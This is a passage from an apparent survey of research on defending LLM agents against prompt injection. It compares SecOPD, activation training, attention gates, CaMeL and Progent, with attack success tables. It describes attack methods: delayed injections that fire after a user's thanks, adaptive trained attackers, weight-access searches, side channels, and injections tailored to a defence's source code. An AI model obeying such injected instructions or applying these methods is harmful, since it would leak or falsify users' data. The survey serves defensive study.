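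SecOPD scores each token separately. The model in training, called the student, writes a response to an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same input with the injection removed and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The score for token z_t is

A_t = log p_teacher(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − log p_student(z_t | injected input, earlier tokens).

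The summary's tokens are about as likely for the teacher as for the student, so their scores are near zero. A token that begins the forwarding might have a probability of 0.5 for the student and 0.001 for the teacher. Its score would be about −6.2, and training would make the token less likely. The teacher can't follow the injection because the injection isn't in its input. This works only in training, where the developer inserted the injection and can remove it.

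To test the method, Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and gave each attacker ten attempts at each of 1,024 text tasks. They counted a success only if two judge models, each asked three times, agreed every time.

| Training | Trained attacker, text tasks | Fixed attacks, text tasks | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack |
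|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 99.4% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign method | 94.0% | 28.9% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

All three hardened versions used training data from the same source, so the large differences in the first column come mainly from the training method. A developer can therefore improve resistance to a trained attacker without generating new attacks, at least on text tasks.

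The AgentDojo figures come from a fixed attack, so they are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts. Yin and colleagues' staged attacker later beat SecOPD in most AgentDyn cases, also with ten attempts. This result is compatible with the 9.0% because the tasks were different, but it shows that the resistance did not extend to agents facing a strong attacker. The 9.0% may also be too low for text tasks, since an attacker trained directly on a resistant model gets few successes to learn from.

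SecOPD matched the original model's average ordinary performance of 88.1% over seven benchmarks, but it made some odd errors. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the original model had solved. SecOPD had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer in 20 of them, and had failed because of faulty mathematics in only four. It also learns to reason as though the injection were absent, which could deprive a monitor of a useful warning.

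### Matching internal activations

SecOPD compares what a model writes with and without an injection. Activation consistency training compares the model's internal state just before it starts to write. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, minimise

Σ over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖ h(injected prompt)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean prompt)[ℓ, t] ‖²,

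where h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The positions are the last few tokens before the reply, typically about six. They belong to the chat template, so they are identical in both prompts. If the model's state there is the same as it would be without the injection, its reply should be nearly the same too. This suits reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering, because the developer doesn't have to supply or score any of them.

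Shah and colleagues compared this method with output training, which teaches the model to reproduce the answer it gave to the clean prompt. Both used the same 500 injections from fixed templates, plus 500 harmless prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each resulting model, with the goal of making the model print a fixed phrase.

These attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, their success rate fell to 37.0% with activation training and 57.4% with output training. Fixed attacks on one benchmark had ranked the two defences in the opposite order, succeeding 29.6% of the time against activation training and 4.4% against output training. A developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have chosen output training, which did worse against a trained attacker.

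The results varied widely between models. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, output training and activation training both brought the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but neither withstood the trained attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training resisted the attacker better but damaged the model's accuracy on clean tasks. Otherwise, both methods roughly preserved ordinary performance, though activation training reduced it slightly more. The experiments used single-turn text tasks, so these rates don't apply directly to an agent that calls tools.

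### Gates on attention

Shilov, Yang and colleagues, in *Heads of Security*, control how much each part of the model reads from untrusted text. The agent's software already knows which tokens came from a tool, and it labels them as untrusted. Each attention head then gets a few learned gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each combination of reading and source label. If a head would have given token j the weight a_j, and the gate for that token's source is g_j, the new weight is

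g_j · a_j / Σ_k g_k · a_k.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between Maria's request and a stranger's instruction in an email. With a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the email, the request gets 91% of the attention. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still read the email and summarise it. Gating attention in this way is the reverse of Pandya and colleagues' ASTRA attack.

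The training uses SecAlign's fixed templates but changes only the gates, which have 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with the 349 million that SecAlign's method trains. Shilov and colleagues then trained separate RL-Hammer attackers on several models and tested each attacker on the other models, using 100 InjecAgent cases with attacker goals held out from training.

| Attacker trained on | ASR on GPT-OSS-20B | ASR on GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | ASR on GPT-OSS-20B with gates |
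|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

This is a transfer matrix for attacker models, with the same base model in all three columns. SecAlign stopped most attacks from the attacker trained on the undefended model but few from the attacker trained on SecAlign itself. In the last column, the attacker trained on the gated model did worse than two attackers trained on other targets, which is a warning sign that its search failed. Shilov and colleagues think this attacker probably had too few rewards to learn from. It succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained on SecAlign.

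An attack with full access to the weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues started from the best algorithm in *Claudini* and had GPT-5.6-Sol revise it 50 times to break the gated model. On AgentDojo cases where a fixed attack had failed, the revised attack reached a 50% success rate after about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, compared with about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ against the undefended model or SecAlign. The increase on InjecAgent was also roughly threefold. The gates therefore increased the computation this attack needed but did not prevent it, and the 10% rate in the table reflects the limits of the trained attackers as well as the strength of the defence.

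The gates reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. On a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence, 54.8% with the gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. SecAlign also made Llama worse at following the user's later instructions once untrusted text had appeared in the conversation. Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign's single-turn training examples led the model to learn behaviour that fails in other formats.

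The staged attacker training that broke SecOPD does not appear in any of the published tests of RETA, activation training or the attention gates.

### Instructions that wait

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that tell the agent to wait for a trigger, such as the user saying thanks, before acting. Maria would get a normal summary of her mail and thank the assistant, which would set off the theft after she had stopped paying attention.

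One study built 896 pairs of injections on AgentDojo. Both injections in a pair had the same goal, document and tools, but one demanded immediate action and the other made the action depend on a trigger in a later message. The agent read the document while doing an ordinary task, and the user supplied the trigger in the next turn. A model hardened with SecAlign blocked every immediate instruction but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, always after the trigger.

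SecAlign's training might explain this. Each training example contains a single turn and an instruction to be carried out immediately, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern rather than to treat all outside text as data. The trigger also arrives in a genuine message from the user, a source the model is meant to trust.

Several unhardened models showed the same weakness, following 16.5% of delayed instructions on average and 2.4% of immediate ones. In tests on nine products, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, delayed instructions succeeded 43% to 83% of the time and a simple immediate one at most 3%, with 30 trials per product. A generator produced the attack texts by combining stock phrases and did not search for the most effective wording. An attacker who optimised the wording could probably succeed more often.

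Existing detectors caught at most 52.7% of the delayed injections when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Szczepaniak and colleagues then trained detectors on examples from their generator. The attacks' live success rate fell from 34.3% to about 8% with retrained versions of existing detectors and to 3.0% with their own, DeFuse, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test attacks came from the same generator as the training examples, which makes them easier to detect. The researchers also acknowledge they did not harden DeFuse against an adaptive attacker.

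### Fixing the plan outside the model

Every defence described so far relies on a model to recognise or ignore an injection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues instead tried to limit what a successful injection could do. Their *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduces CaMeL, in which one model writes the whole plan as a short program after seeing the user's request but no outside text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program is written in a restricted form of Python, which makes the flow of information easier to track.

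Ordinary software, not a language model, then runs the program. When a step requires understanding an email, a second model with no access to tools reads it and returns a value. The software labels each value with its source and the people allowed to see it. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against a written policy.

For Maria's mail summary, the program fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. It contains no step that sends mail, and an email cannot add one. If she instead asks the assistant to send the budget to whoever requested it in her latest email, the program does contain a sending step, and a stranger's email could supply the address. Because the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted source, the policy can block the call or require Maria's confirmation.

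CaMeL's design guarantees that injected text cannot add tool calls to the plan or move labelled data past the policy. The guarantee holds however long the attacker searches for a string, provided the labels are correct, the policy is sound and the software has no errors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AgentDojo injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded against it. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

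Some kinds of harm remain possible. A stranger's email can still make the summary false, because the design protects actions, not the text Maria reads. Debenedetti and colleagues also demonstrated two side channels in their system, which leak information without an explicit transfer. In one, the attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops can reveal something about private data. Labels can also be wrong from the start, since the software treats a stranger's text as Maria's if she pastes it into her request. And if the assistant asks for confirmation too often, she may start approving everything.

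The fixed plan also rules out some useful work. Narisetty et al. give the example of a user who asks the agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. Here the email has to influence what the agent does. AgentDyn's tasks all depend on outside instructions, so they are much harder for such a system than most of AgentDojo's. He et al. left CaMeL out of their comparison because a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant on some benchmark tasks and withholds information the agent needs on others.

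### Rules for each tool call

Progent, another defence of this kind, lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading tool results, so an attacker can try to manipulate it through those results. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar tools, tested this weakness with an injection that presented the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorised.

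They ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites.

| Condition | ASR | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The attacker knew the defence, but the adaptive text was a single handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to follow it, which would lower the attack's success rate regardless of what Progent's rules allowed. The office tasks, a third of the test, were also uninformative because no attack succeeded on them even without a defence. The test showed Progent's drawbacks more clearly, as the agent completed far fewer user tasks with it and made about 15 times as many model calls.

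Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues did not run a gradient search or any other optimised attack, and they consider such a test the main open question for these defences.

Some evidence suggests that attackers could find more weaknesses by studying a defence's code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes experiments in which AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote injections tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% across Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, which also restricts the agent's actions.

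An attacker facing a strict set of rules could also look for harm that the rules permit. For example, if Maria's assistant is allowed to reply to her colleagues, an injection could put a false figure into a reply without triggering a forbidden tool call.
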